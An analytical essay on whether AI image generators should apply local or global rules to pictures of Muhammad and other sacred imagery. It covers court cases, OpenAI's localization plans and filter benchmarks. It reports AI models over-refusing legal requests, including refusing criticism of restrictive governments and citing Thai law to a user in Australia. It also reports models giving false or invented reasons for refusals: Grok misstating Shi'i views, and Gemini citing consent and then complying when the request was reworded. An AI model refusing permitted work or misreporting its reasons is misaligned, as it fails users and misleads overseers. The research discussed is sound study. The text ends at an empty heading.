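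Dawn's *Twitter restores access to blasphemous content in Pakistan* (2014) reports that Twitter restored all the posts a month later because Pakistani officials had not supplied further information. Campaigners had used the published requests to put pressure on the company, and some doubted that the PTA had the authority to make them. Publishing the requests mattered more here than limiting the block to one country, because few people would have known there was anything to contest if Twitter had withheld the posts silently.

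Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* lists five tests that the company, which owns Facebook, now applies before it restricts a post in one country: legality, legitimacy, necessity, proportionality and external risks. The company still receives government demands to restrict content, including one in August 2026 from Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security covering 100 Facebook pages and profiles, according to Meta's *Case studies*.

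None of this applies neatly to an image generator. If a generator refuses requests from Pakistan, a user in Copenhagen can still make a cartoon of Muhammad and send it to Lahore. The refusal may protect a user there from the consequences of his own request, and the company from a ban, but it does little for a believer in Lahore who doesn't want to come across the picture.

### How far a court's order can reach

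Blocking by country works only if courts accept it. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided two cases about this, neither of which concerned religion.

The first case concerned the right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for one's own name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google 100,000 euros for refusing to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the court held that EU law requires removal only from the versions for EU member states. Google must also prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the links through a foreign version.

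Although Google appeared to have won, Zalnieriute (2020) points out that the court added in paragraph 72 that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal either. A national authority may order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) argues that this passage largely neutralises Google's victory.

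Nine days later the court ruled on a complaint by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician whom a Facebook user had insulted. The court held that an Austrian court could order Facebook to remove the illegal comment, and that EU law did not prevent the order from applying worldwide, within the limits of international law, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). It did not specify those limits, and sent the case back to Austria for a final decision.

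Under the operative text of *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited*, the order could also cover posts with equivalent wording, but only if Facebook did not have to assess them independently. By that reasoning, a court could probably ban copies of one particular caricature. It would find it harder to order an image company to refuse every similar drawing, because somebody would have to judge each new one.

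A European government that lets its courts restrict what users in Lahore see is in a weak position to object when a court in Lahore tries to restrict what users in Copenhagen see. Meta says in *Global restrictions* that it occasionally receives such worldwide demands and strongly opposes them. It may not always win. In February 2014 an American appeals court ordered Google to take *Innocence of Muslims* off YouTube (Reidy, 2014, *US court orders Google to remove Innocence of Muslims film from YouTube*). An actress in the film said that the producers had deceived her, and she claimed copyright in her performance. A larger panel of judges reversed the order in 2015. For more than a year, her copyright claim had kept the film off YouTube, which governments objecting to blasphemy had failed to do. This resembles the imbalance that Talal Asad complained of.

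### Localization of AI systems

Localization means adapting an AI system to a country's language, law or values. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out the company's approach. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that followed the local curriculum. No version may enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or help to exclude or manipulate people. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each response what kind of content is missing and why.

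These commitments leave much room for a local rule on pictures of Muhammad. A caricature isn't a fact, so the promise about facts does not clearly protect it. The promise of notice covers omissions that the law requires, but does not specifically cover omissions out of respect for custom. It also applies to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, whereas a government might want its own version of them.

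The UAE apparently does. On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother, on a version for the country's government. This version would speak the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to adapt to Emirati law, with a notice whenever a restriction applied. OpenAI makes such versions by giving an existing model extra training, because building a new one for each country would cost too much.

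OpenAI's later announcements have mostly concerned other kinds of localization. OpenAI now lets some customers have their requests processed inside the UAE, but the service does not support image generation, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with Chile to train civil servants and help local startups. Neither announcement changes what users may ask ChatGPT to draw.

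### Do local restrictions stay local?

If each country is to have its own rule, Pakistan's rule must not affect users in Denmark. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study Meta's Oversight Board published in July 2026, gives some reason to doubt that AI companies can keep such rules apart. In March 2026, researchers tested ten language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, sending every request from an internet address in Australia, mostly to servers in the United States.

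They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, they named four targets: a leader, the leader's office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. Seven requests, each repeated five times, produced 13,524 usable responses. Two of the seven requests were for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick.

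The models refused 14 per cent of requests for criticism when the target was in a permissive place and 34 per cent when it was in a restrictive one. After adjusting for differences among models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were almost nine times as high for the restrictive group. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be between about three and 27. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its free press, so local law can't be the whole explanation.

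The models also differed widely. xAI's Grok 4 Fast never refused to write the criticism. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 per cent of requests for permissive places and 59 per cent for restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not apply to somebody in Australia.

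Other kinds of request showed no such gap in refusals. The models declined to give opinions on governments 41 per cent of the time for both groups, and they refused more than nine in ten requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to say people should support the permissive governments. But they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, and often mentioned the risk to the protester.

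The Board did not establish why this happened. The cause may be patterns in the training data, too much caution introduced in later training, or deliberate company policy, and the models' own explanations are not reliable evidence. The researchers wrote only in English, requested political text rather than religious images, and tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots that most people use.

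The study still matters for pictures of Muhammad, because a language model checks requests first in OpenAI's image system. News reports about drawings of the Prophet often describe arrests, riots and murders. A model trained on them could learn that the subject is dangerous and refuse the art history teacher in Minnesota, although no law against such images applies to her and no employee decided to refuse her. A location filter can limit Pakistan's rule to users in Pakistan, but a tendency to refuse that a model learned in training applies wherever the company uses the model.

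This may not have happened with religious images. A company could also notice such a pattern and remove it through training, as the makers of the less cautious models may have done. But the company would have to test for it in each country, and the Board complains that AI companies have not explained how they handle conflicts between local laws and human rights.

### Countries and communities

The case for local rules assumes that a country's borders roughly match those of a religious community. They matched poorly when Google restricted *Innocence of Muslims*. Timberg (2012), in *Google's anti-Muslim video restriction and speech control*, counted five countries where people could not easily watch the trailer: Egypt, Libya, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan. More than a quarter of the world's Muslims lived in these countries, but most lived elsewhere. India alone had about a billion non-Muslims,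 so the restrictions covered roughly twice as many non-Muslims as Muslims.

Minorities fare badly when the rule follows the majority. A Shi'i family in eastern Saudi Arabia may want the kind of portrait that Sistani permits, but the state's religious authorities are strict Sunnis. In Bahrain, most citizens are Shi'i but the royal family is Sunni, so a company looking for the local norm might find that the public and the rulers disagree. In Pakistan, courts sentence some Christians to death under a law that Christians did not choose.

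Country-specific rules don't help Muslims who live where the images remain available. In 2012, some protested outside Google's London headquarters because a block in Cairo did nothing for them. A Muslim in Copenhagen who believes that nobody may draw the Prophet gets no protection from a rule based on Danish law. The same approach makes a Danish engineer in Dubai live under a restriction he doesn't believe in.

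Dissenters lose most clearly under territorial rules. After Twitter withheld the posts in Pakistan, former Muslims led the protest against it, according to Ex-Muslims of North America's *Twitter caves to pressure from secular community* (2014). The territorial rule still applied to their posts even though they had left the community. Sana Saleem, who co-founded the Pakistani group Bolo Bhi, told Dawn that officials used the same process to limit political dissent. That month Facebook had blocked the page of Laal, a popular left-leaning Pakistani band, at the government's request, and then reversed its decision.

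Governments that claim to speak for believers often object to other content too. Bangladesh's complaint in 2010 covered pictures of politicians as well as of Muhammad. A 2017 Facebook transparency report listed 177 items restricted in Pakistan under laws against blasphemy and "condemnation of the country's independence", according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *Facebook blocks Dawn.com post in Pakistan 'based on local law'*. Facebook reported them as one total, so outsiders could not tell how many concerned religion.

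A defender of local rules can answer that every political system binds minorities and dissenters. Danish law binds Danes who voted against it, and nobody concludes that Denmark should have no laws. This answer is fair for a democracy where the losing side can campaign to change the rule, but it is weak where such campaigning can itself lead to a blasphemy charge.

### Is "follow the local norm" a global rule?

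A company could apply one procedure everywhere by following the local norm, as it could by following local law, but its head office would still have to decide what counts as the norm. In Pakistan, it could follow the law, which forbids insulting the Prophet; custom, which would probably also rule out a respectful portrait; or the government's 2014 demands, which went further still and also covered a pornographic actress.

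A policy that varies by place would also have to set limits. Hardly anybody thinks a company should help a government persecute people because persecution is the local norm. OpenAI, through its fixed rules, and Meta, through its five tests, both put a worldwide standard above the local one, so neither simply follows local demands. Local rules were supposed to replace decisions made at head office, but head office would still set the limits, though it would have fewer decisions to make.

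Letting each country decide contradicts the beliefs of people on both sides. Someone who thinks that God forbids everybody to draw Muhammad will not accept that Danes may settle the question for Denmark, nor will someone who thinks that every person has a right to satire accept that Pakistan's parliament may settle it for Pakistan. This may be a reasonable truce, since each side gets its way somewhere, but it is not neutral between them. The policy also affects other disputes. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of gay rights, where ChatGPT might tell a user that a question breaks the law. A company that defers to Pakistan on Muhammad out of respect for local norms needs a reason not to defer to that country on gay rights.

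### Letting users or communities choose

A company could base the rule on the user instead of the location. A Sunni user in Copenhagen could set her account never to show prophets, and a Shi'i user in Basra could allow respectful portraits. OpenAI already allows some personalization within its fixed rules. Personal settings suit a norm that binds only members of a religious community better than geographic rules do, because believers who move abroad keep their settings and dissenters at home can choose their own.

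Letting users choose their own settings does not help people who think the norm against depicting Muhammad binds everyone. A Sunni user can block caricatures in her own account, but her classmate can still generate one and send it to her. The company must also choose the default settings, and because most people never change them, the defaults would be close to a global rule.

In Pakistan the settings themselves could endanger users, because a prosecutor or blackmailer could use a list of accounts that had turned on pictures of the Prophet. The company could avoid storing the choice, or offer only settings that make the generator stricter, which would reveal less about who had rejected the norm against depicting him.

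Communities could also choose for their members. A mosque, a school or a publisher might manage a group of accounts and apply its own rule to them, and people who joined voluntarily could leave if they disliked it. But managers don't always choose what the community wants. Under such a system, Hamline University could have blocked pictures of Muhammad for all its staff, and its administrators might well have done so in the autumn of 2022. The art history teacher's own employer would then have blocked her miniature, even though it was legal in the United States.

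### The five requests under local rules

| Request | Rule set by national law | Rule set by the user |
|---|---|---|
| A. Copy of a miniature, Minnesota | Draw | Draw |
| B. Veiled devotional portrait, Isfahan | Probably draw | Draw |
| C. Caricature, Danish magazine | Draw | Draw |
| D. Same caricature, Lahore | Refuse and explain | Draw |
| E. Portrait of a Sikh Guru | Depends on the country | Draw |

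The second column assumes that users have not switched off the kind of picture they request. For Request B, it also assumes that the company serves Iran. Iranian law punishes insults to the Prophet, but a veiled portrait for prayer is not an insult, and a Tehran mural shows him in much the same way.

National law separates Requests C and D, which are so difficult to handle under the uniform policies. The magazine gets its drawing because Danish law permits it, while the student gets a refusal and, if the company keeps its word, a message that Pakistani law is the reason. The company then avoids pretending that the picture is wrong in itself, but it still helps enforce a law that human rights experts condemn. A student who can disguise his location can also get around the refusal in a minute.

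Request E does not include the country where the maker of the children's video lives, so a company that follows national law must find that out before it can answer. National law may also do little to help Sikhs. They are a minority in every country, including India, where most of them live, so any legal protection for images of their Gurus would depend on a mostly non-Sikh parliament.

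## What AI image generators do, and whether they can apply a finer rule

Under any policy, an image generator would have to recognise forbidden pictures and draw the rest. Companies publish little about their generators' current rules. Research on image filters is a better guide to whether a generator could apply a finer rule, one that treats a devotional portrait or a scholarly copy differently from a caricature.

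### OpenAI's test results

Before releasing an image model, OpenAI tests its safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 groups religious figures and religious satire with several other subjects in a category called "Other". OpenAI reports three possible outcomes for the two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and for the previous model:

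| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

Ordinary users would see different rates, because the testers were trying to get forbidden pictures. The category also covers compromising pictures of real people and attempts to trick the safeguards, and OpenAI does not say how many of the prompts concerned religion, or Muhammad in particular. OpenAI warns that the automated system that labelled the results may have made mistakes. The differences between Sunburst and Images 2.0 in this category are small enough to be due to chance.

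The card also doesn't state the rule that the safeguards enforce, so the percentages are hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks for Muhammad holding a bomb, and the generator draws a dignified man in a turban instead. That picture is safe if OpenAI forbids only insulting pictures of prophets, but unsafe if it forbids every picture of Muhammad. The 74.5 per cent could therefore include many respectful portraits of Muhammad or none.

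When testers tried to get sexual images, Sunburst produced a safe picture only 10.4 per cent of the time, and the safeguards blocked nearly everything else. For political images, the safe share was 90.4 per cent. The share for the category with religious figures is much closer to the political one, so the system seems to answer most bad requests there by drawing something acceptable.

The footnote's wording that religious figures "should be protected against" would literally rule out a nativity scene, which OpenAI almost certainly does not intend. OpenAI also says it now judges its safeguards more by the harm an image could do and less by whether a prompt matches a list of topics. This approach is consistent with Joanne Jang's 2025 statement against blanket refusals, and it would probably favour the household in Isfahan.

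### Grok's refusal

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, has gone from very permissive to very restrictive. When it gained an image generator in 2024, it drew Muhammad holding a bomb, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn't reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. ChatGPT rejected such prompts, citing terms of service that prohibited disrespect to religious figures.

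In February 2026 the American activist Laura Loomer asked Grok for a picture of Muhammad, and it refused. Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026) quotes Grok's explanation that most of the world's roughly two billion Muslims consider such pictures blasphemous, and that there is a "near-universal Islamic consensus across Sunni, Shia, and most other schools of thought" against making them, whatever the style, historical context or intention. Loomer replied that she lived in the United States and asked why Grok was worried about offending Muslims there.

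Grok's answer was right about the leading Sunni institutions but wrong about Shi'i Islam. Sistani, the most senior Shi'i cleric in Iraq, permits respectful pictures, and artists of both branches painted the Prophet for centuries. A Shi'i user who received this answer would get a false account of his own tradition from an American company's chatbot. The answer also went well beyond Loomer's request by ruling out every style and historical context, so it in effect excluded the art history teacher's miniature and the Isfahan household's portrait too.

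The published rules for Grok do not explain the refusal. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect in August, does not mention religious figures, blasphemy or satire, but it forbids users to generate content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction". That wording roughly amounts to following local law, so Loomer could have her picture but the student in Lahore could not have his caricature. The document is six months newer than Loomer's request, so it cannot show which rule applied to her.

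Two other clauses might matter. One forbids depicting a person "in a defamatory manner" or in a false light. Many Muslims would say that a drawing of Muhammad with a bomb does this, but the clause is about privacy and publicity rights, which presumably don't cover someone who died in 632. The other requires users to respect the company's "guardrails" but doesn't list them. A user who reworded a refused request for a picture of Muhammad could therefore break the policy by getting around a restriction it doesn't state.

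Other companies are no more specific about prophets. The five providers that Riccio, Curto and Oliver audited all banned "shocking" content without saying whose reaction counts. A developer that builds for one region can be more open about whose norms it follows. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a Qatari system whose image generator, Oryx-IG, is meant for Qatari, Arab and Islamic settings. Its developers collected pictures of regional landmarks, clothing, food and everyday scenes, which are rare in the training data of general-purpose generators. They then trained the model further on people's preferences, because users in the region expect pictures to respect local norms of modesty and behaviour. Such training can enforce a norm without refusing requests, because it changes what the generator draws by default.

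### Why a chatbot's explanation is weak evidence

Grok's answer may not reflect company policy, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a refusal whatever caused it. The company might have put a rule about Muhammad into the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. But a separate filter might have blocked the request, or Grok might have learned from news reports in its training data that the subject leads to violence. The Oversight Board's study of political speech found models refusing requests that were legal at the user's location, and treated the models' explanations as unreliable.

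In OpenAI's system, the chatbot's explanation for a blocked picture can differ from the actual cause. If the model that checks the finished picture blocks it, the chatbot may have to explain a decision it did not make.

ChatGPT's explanations have also varied. In the *Guardian*'s report, the reason was disrespect to religious figures. ZeroHedge's *AI Program Refuses To Generate Image Of Muhammad*, a post on a partisan website, quotes ChatGPT as saying that the ban is a security measure based on "risk avoidance, not principle". Nobody has confirmed that OpenAI has such a rule. The two reasons would lead to quite different policies, since a company worried about disrespect could allow the veiled portrait, but one worried about attacks might refuse it, as Yale University Press removed an Ottoman print from Jytte Klausen's book.

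The *Guardian*'s hijab experiment in October 2026 is another example. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman, on the grounds that it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent. The newspaper had used an AI-generated picture, so there was no real person to give consent. When the testers asked Gemini to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab. If consent had been the obstacle, the new wording should have made no difference. The wording of the first request probably triggered the refusal, and Gemini then produced a reason that sounded appropriate.

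A researcher could learn more about a generator's actual rule by comparing many requests than by asking it for an explanation. She could request a respectful portrait of Muhammad, then the same portrait of Ali, Jesus, the Buddha and an unnamed Arab merchant. She could repeat each request dozens of times and from several countries, then add a bomb or a halo of flames. A generator that drew everyone except Muhammad would seem to have a rule about him, while one that refused only the pictures with bombs would seem to have a rule about insult or violence. Loomer urged her followers to try other chatbots and post the answers, but people are more likely to post a striking refusal than an ordinary picture, so their posts would be a poor measure of how often each generator refuses.

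### Devotion, scholarship and mockery

A company that wanted a finer rule would need its system to sort depictions of Muhammad by kind. The system should often be able to tell devotion from mockery. A veil, a halo of flames and a setting from the ascension story suggest devotion, while a grotesque face or a bomb suggests mockery. Some pictures would be ambiguous, such as *Charlie Hebdo*'s January 2015 cover of a weeping Muhammad, but a filter does not need to be perfect to treat the five requests sensibly.

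Scholarship is harder to recognise, because it depends on how somebody uses a picture. A rule that allowed devotional images would also allow the art history teacher's miniature, which was respectful to begin with. But Klausen wanted to print Westergaard's cartoon in an academic book, and her copy would have looked the same as the one in *Jyllands-Posten*, so checking the finished picture could not distinguish the two uses. The system would have to rely on what the user wrote, and users could falsely claim to be writing a book.

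A company could partly avoid this problem by letting its generator copy existing caricatures but not invent new ones. A historian usually needs the original cartoon, so this rule would rarely hinder her work. A publisher could upload a damaged scan for repair. Someone who wanted to mock could upload the same scan, but he would only get back a picture he already had.

To make these distinctions, a system must understand what a picture means to the people it concerns and be able to apply a written rule about it. Researchers have tested both abilities, though not on this dispute.

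### What local knowledge adds

CuRSE-Bench, by Jang and colleagues, tests whether knowing a culture changes judgements about harm. It includes symbols, gestures and practices that look ordinary to outsiders but have a harmful meaning in some places. In parts of East Asia, writing a person's name in a certain colour of ink marks them as dead. In the benchmark's Middle Eastern material, a charm buried at a doorway can lead to an accusation of sorcery and the risk of a blasphemy charge.

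Each item needed at least two independent documentary sources. Two student researchers for each region also had to agree that it was harmful there, and at least one of them was a native speaker of a local language. A language model then wrote everyday scenes around the accepted items, and native speakers checked the results. This produced 10,709 culture-specific prompts. The researchers added 2,648 prompts about harms that people anywhere would recognise, such as fraud and self-harm.

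Seven AI judges, all using the same language model, scored every prompt from 0 to 10 for a named type of harm. Six of them each received a short description of one region's history, religion and norms, and instructions to act as an anthropologist who studied that region. The seventh received neither. On the culture-specific prompts, the judge for the relevant region gave an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the seventh judge. On the general harms, the seventh judge's average was only 0.02 higher.

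That second comparison rules out the possibility that a judge playing an anthropologist is just harsher about everything. The researchers also gave the East Asian judge the description of Europe, and its average score on East Asian items fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it gave with no description. So the judge did better with the right description than with none, and slightly worse with the wrong one. The filters built into several image generators missed most of the culture-specific prompts, possibly because they look mainly for nudity, gore and obvious slurs.

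The gap of 0.82 points is real but modest, and the judge without cultural knowledge still rated these prompts as fairly harmful. However, its instructions named the type of harm to look for. A filter in ordinary use would not have that information, so it might miss more.

The benchmark is much less informative about pictures of Muhammad because it excludes contested items, which are the disputes a company most needs help with. The paper acknowledges that the line between harmful and contested items is most fragile in politics and religion, where outsiders are least able to draw it.

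CuRSE-Bench's selection rules would probably have excluded the famous caricatures too, because an item had to look unremarkable to people outside its region. After 2005, hardly any newspaper reader would have found a drawing of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban unremarkable. The benchmark measures what a judge misses through ignorance, but Rose and the ambassadors who wrote to the Danish prime minister all knew that many Muslims objected to the drawings and still disagreed about what a newspaper should do.

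The six regions would also be a poor basis for a rule. The researchers grouped Pakistan with the Islamic world and put it under the Middle Eastern judge, but they put Bangladesh and Indonesia in South Asia with India, Thailand and Vietnam. A single Middle Eastern judge would have to give one score to a veiled portrait that Al-Azhar forbids and Sistani allows. A score of 5 would indicate moderate harm, which matches neither authority's position.

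### The same picture under five policies

A company could write its own rule for an AI judge to apply, instead of asking the judge what "the Middle East" thinks. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well filters apply such rules. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, starts with pictures from an existing set of harmful images. For each one, an image editor changed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, which produced 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures.

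Human annotators then labelled all the pictures under five policies written by Google's Gemini. The first policy permits almost all expression, and the fifth is the law of an imaginary theocracy that forbids even pictures of a kiss. No picture was unsafe under the first policy, but 59 per cent of the same pictures were unsafe under the fifth, so "unsafe" here meant that a picture broke a particular policy.

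Two of the policies mention religion in ways that affect depictions of Muhammad. The first lists religious symbols used in a way "some might find blasphemous" among its examples of permitted content. The fifth bans caricatures that mock "the Almighty or the Holy Prophets" but counts reverent images of prophets as safe. Even this deliberately extreme policy is close to Sistani's position and much more permissive than Al-Azhar's. Gemini seems to have equated blasphemy with disrespect and left out religious objections to respectful pictures. A company that asked an AI system to draft its rule on religious images could easily get the same omission.

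The filters often failed to follow the policy they were given. The table shows results for two general-purpose models that can read images, two specialised filters, and the best version of the researchers' own filter. Under the first policy, the score is the percentage of pictures the filter correctly accepted. Under the others, it is the F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most of the forbidden pictures without flagging many permitted ones.

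| Model | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| GLM-4V-9B (general) | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |
| Llama Guard (filter) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| LlavaGuard-7B (filter) | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 |
| Piao and colleagues' filter | 54 | 23 | 36 | 73 | 66 |

The high scores under the strictest policy are less impressive than they look, because 59 per cent of the pictures were unsafe and a filter that rejected everything would score about 74. GLM-4V scored 73, and under the most permissive policy it rejected every picture, although all of them were allowed. Llama Guard made the opposite mistake, scoring 100 when everything was allowed and 0 under three of the other four policies. Neither model's decisions seem to have depended much on the policy.

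Training on one policy could make this worse. When Piao and colleagues trained a model on correct answers under the most permissive policy, it learned to accept everything and scored 0 under the other four. Training on the strictest policy raised the score under that policy from 70 to 84, but the model then wrongly rejected about six in ten pictures under the most permissive one. If a company trained its filter on a ban on depicting Muhammad and later decided to allow respectful pictures, the filter might keep refusing them.

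The researchers also tried training the model to describe harmful content, then rewarding it for correct verdicts under the policy it was given. In one example, the policy allowed guns in museum exhibits. An older filter rejected a photograph of an antique revolver in a display, while a version of the new one accepted it, citing the museum-like setting. The art history teacher needs the same kind of judgement, since a cautious filter would treat her miniature's subject as risky. On average, however, the best version of the new filter scored 49.4, barely above the 48.7 scored by the general-purpose Qwen model from the same family.

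These results come from fairly small models, and the best systems of late 2026 are far more capable. OpenAI's monitor, for example, is trained to reason about its policies and the intent behind a prompt, and it may follow a changed rule much more reliably. The pictures also came from a collection organised around general harms, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would apply the clause on prophets.

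Researchers could adapt the paired-picture method to this dispute by taking a miniature of Muhammad preaching and making two altered versions, one with a bomb in his hand and one with his face veiled. They could then write three policies, based on Al-Azhar's ban, Sistani's conditions and the law of incitement. A filter that applied these policies correctly would reject all three pictures under the first, only the one with the bomb under the second, and perhaps none under the third. Until somebody runs such a test, companies can only guess whether their filters can tell these pictures apart.

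### When the raters disagree

People have to supply the right answers that a filter learns from. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter that scores chatbot answers in Arabic and English. It checks only text, not pictures, but its developers had to turn a region's norms into numbers. The filter gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for safety and one for how well it fits Arab cultural norms. In the researchers' example, a user asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat. An answer that calls it a delicacy is safe by ordinary standards but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

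The researchers looked at answers that users of the Fanar chatbot had flagged as culturally wrong to find out which subjects mattered. They built a test of 1,008 questions in eight categories, one of which is religious insult and blasphemy. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,448 answers, most of them by chatbots, and gave a quarter of them an average score below 3. Two Arabic-focused models did better than general-purpose models, but about 20 per cent of their answers still fell below that mark, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the general-purpose models.

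The annotators agreed only moderately. On average, each one's rating differed by 0.80 points from the mean of the other two. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 would be perfect, came to 0.64. Among the largest disagreements, the researchers found plain mistakes, answers with invented facts, subjects that were open to debate, and raters who were uncomfortable with factual questions about sensitive matters. That discomfort resembles a student's objection at Hamline to a history lesson that others considered simply informative.

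FanarGuard's ratings differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points, so by this measure it did about as well as one of the annotators, which is good for a small model. But if a filter copies the average of three people's ratings, its ratings can't be more certain than theirs. The average also doesn't distinguish an answer that everybody finds mediocre from one that some people find perfect and others find offensive. A respectful portrait of Muhammad would probably be the second kind. If a strict Sunni rated it 1 and a follower of Sistani rated it 5, the average would be 3, and the filter would learn to rate the portrait as slightly awkward.

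The researchers avoided part of this difficulty by focusing on sharp contrasts between Arab and Western views and not trying to model differences among Arab communities. That may be good enough for how a chatbot discusses frog meat, but it is a poor fit for pictures of the Prophet, because one of the main disagreements is between Muslims in Cairo and Muslims in Najaf.

A technical choice can easily favour one side. Fatehkia and colleagues needed far more ratings for their training data than people could provide, so they used a panel of language models. They averaged the panel's scores for safety but took the lowest score for cultural fit, so the strictest model's score always determined the cultural rating. This is a cautious way to avoid offending people, but applied to images it would settle the dispute between Al-Azhar and Sistani in favour of Al-Azhar, and few users would know.

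### Following a rule and choosing one

Fatehkia and colleagues distinguish the technical problem of making a model follow a set of values from the problem of deciding which values it should follow. The benchmarks mostly measure progress on the first problem. SafeEditBench, for example, measures only whether a filter follows the policy it is given, so a filter that enforces the theocracy's ban on kissing is scored as correct.

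The difference matters less when someone with a clear right to choose has already chosen. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a set of rules for an Arab book publisher. The model must not mention pork or alcohol, so friends in a story who go for a drink have coffee or juice. It may portray romance only within engagement or marriage. The model only needs to follow these instructions, because a publisher may decide what goes into its own books, and the many readers who would dislike the rules can buy from another publisher.

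A company that serves Copenhagen, Isfahan and Lahore with one product has no such customer to defer to. It could write a rule that allows respectful drawings of any religious figure and faithful copies of historical pictures, but forbids new pictures that ridicule a prophet. A capable system could probably apply this rule to most requests. It would give the teacher and the household their pictures and refuse the Danish magazine and the student in Lahore. But the same system could apply Al-Azhar's rule or Rose's just as well, and the benchmarks don't show which of the three rules is right.

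Better filters do weaken the argument that a generator must refuse every depiction of Muhammad because it cannot distinguish a miniature from a caricature. If a system can distinguish them, refusing both is the company's choice, and the company owes the teacher and the household a reason other than the limits of its technology.

Engineers also make some of these choices through technical settings that do not look like policy. FanarGuard lets whoever installs it set the score below which it blocks an answer. If a similar filter for images gave the veiled portrait a 3, the household in Isfahan would get its picture with a threshold of 2.5 but not with one of 3.5. The engineer who set the threshold would not have read a fatwa in either case, and the household would see only the result, not the threshold.

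## Other communities' image rules: Sikh Gurus, the swastika and Zwarte Piet

Sikh leaders have written to AI companies about how their systems portray the Gurus, and a filter that can apply Al-Azhar's ban can also apply a Sikh one. A company that refuses to draw Muhammad because believers object has to decide whether to give other people's objections equal weight. The swastika and Zwarte Piet, a blackface character in a Dutch children's festival, are harder cases because some people cherish images that others want to get rid of.

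### The Sikh rulings

The ten human Gurus taught in India between about 1500 and 1708. Since then the Sikhs' Guru has been their scripture, whose verses they call Gurbani. Two institutions in Amritsar rule on how people may portray the human Gurus. One is the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), an elected body that runs Punjab's historic Sikh temples, or gurdwaras. The other is the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh temporal authority. The SGPC appoints the Akal Takht's head, the jathedar.

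In 1934 an SGPC advisory committee prohibited portrayals of the Gurus and their families, according to The Tribune's *Akal Takht tells filmmakers not to portray Sikh Gurus till guidelines framed*. ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* reports that in 2003 the SGPC passed a resolution against actors playing the Gurus, and that a sub-committee extended it to animation in 2019. In December 2022 the SGPC banned portrayals in every kind of film "till further decision", citing repeated objections from Sikhs.

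The Sikh scholar Dharam Singh told ThePrint that actors are unacceptable because no actor can be like the Guru and an actor will go on to play other parts. The second objection doesn't apply to animation, since a drawn figure doesn't take other roles. It applies better to an image generator, which could later give the Guru's face to a gangster. Dharam Singh supported the ban on actors but thought the SGPC had become too strict in extending it, although he accepted that it had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who object.

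The SGPC has not always followed its own rule. In 2014 it allowed an animated film about the four sons of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Guru, and in 2016 it let government vans show the film across Punjab. It also praised *Nanak Shah Fakir*, a film about the first Guru, before turning against it. *Are these paintings of Sikh Gurus for real?* (Sidhu, 2023) recounts that the producers replaced the actor with an animated figure and released the film in 2018. The Akal Takht banned it that year.

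### Dhruv Rathee and the AI companies

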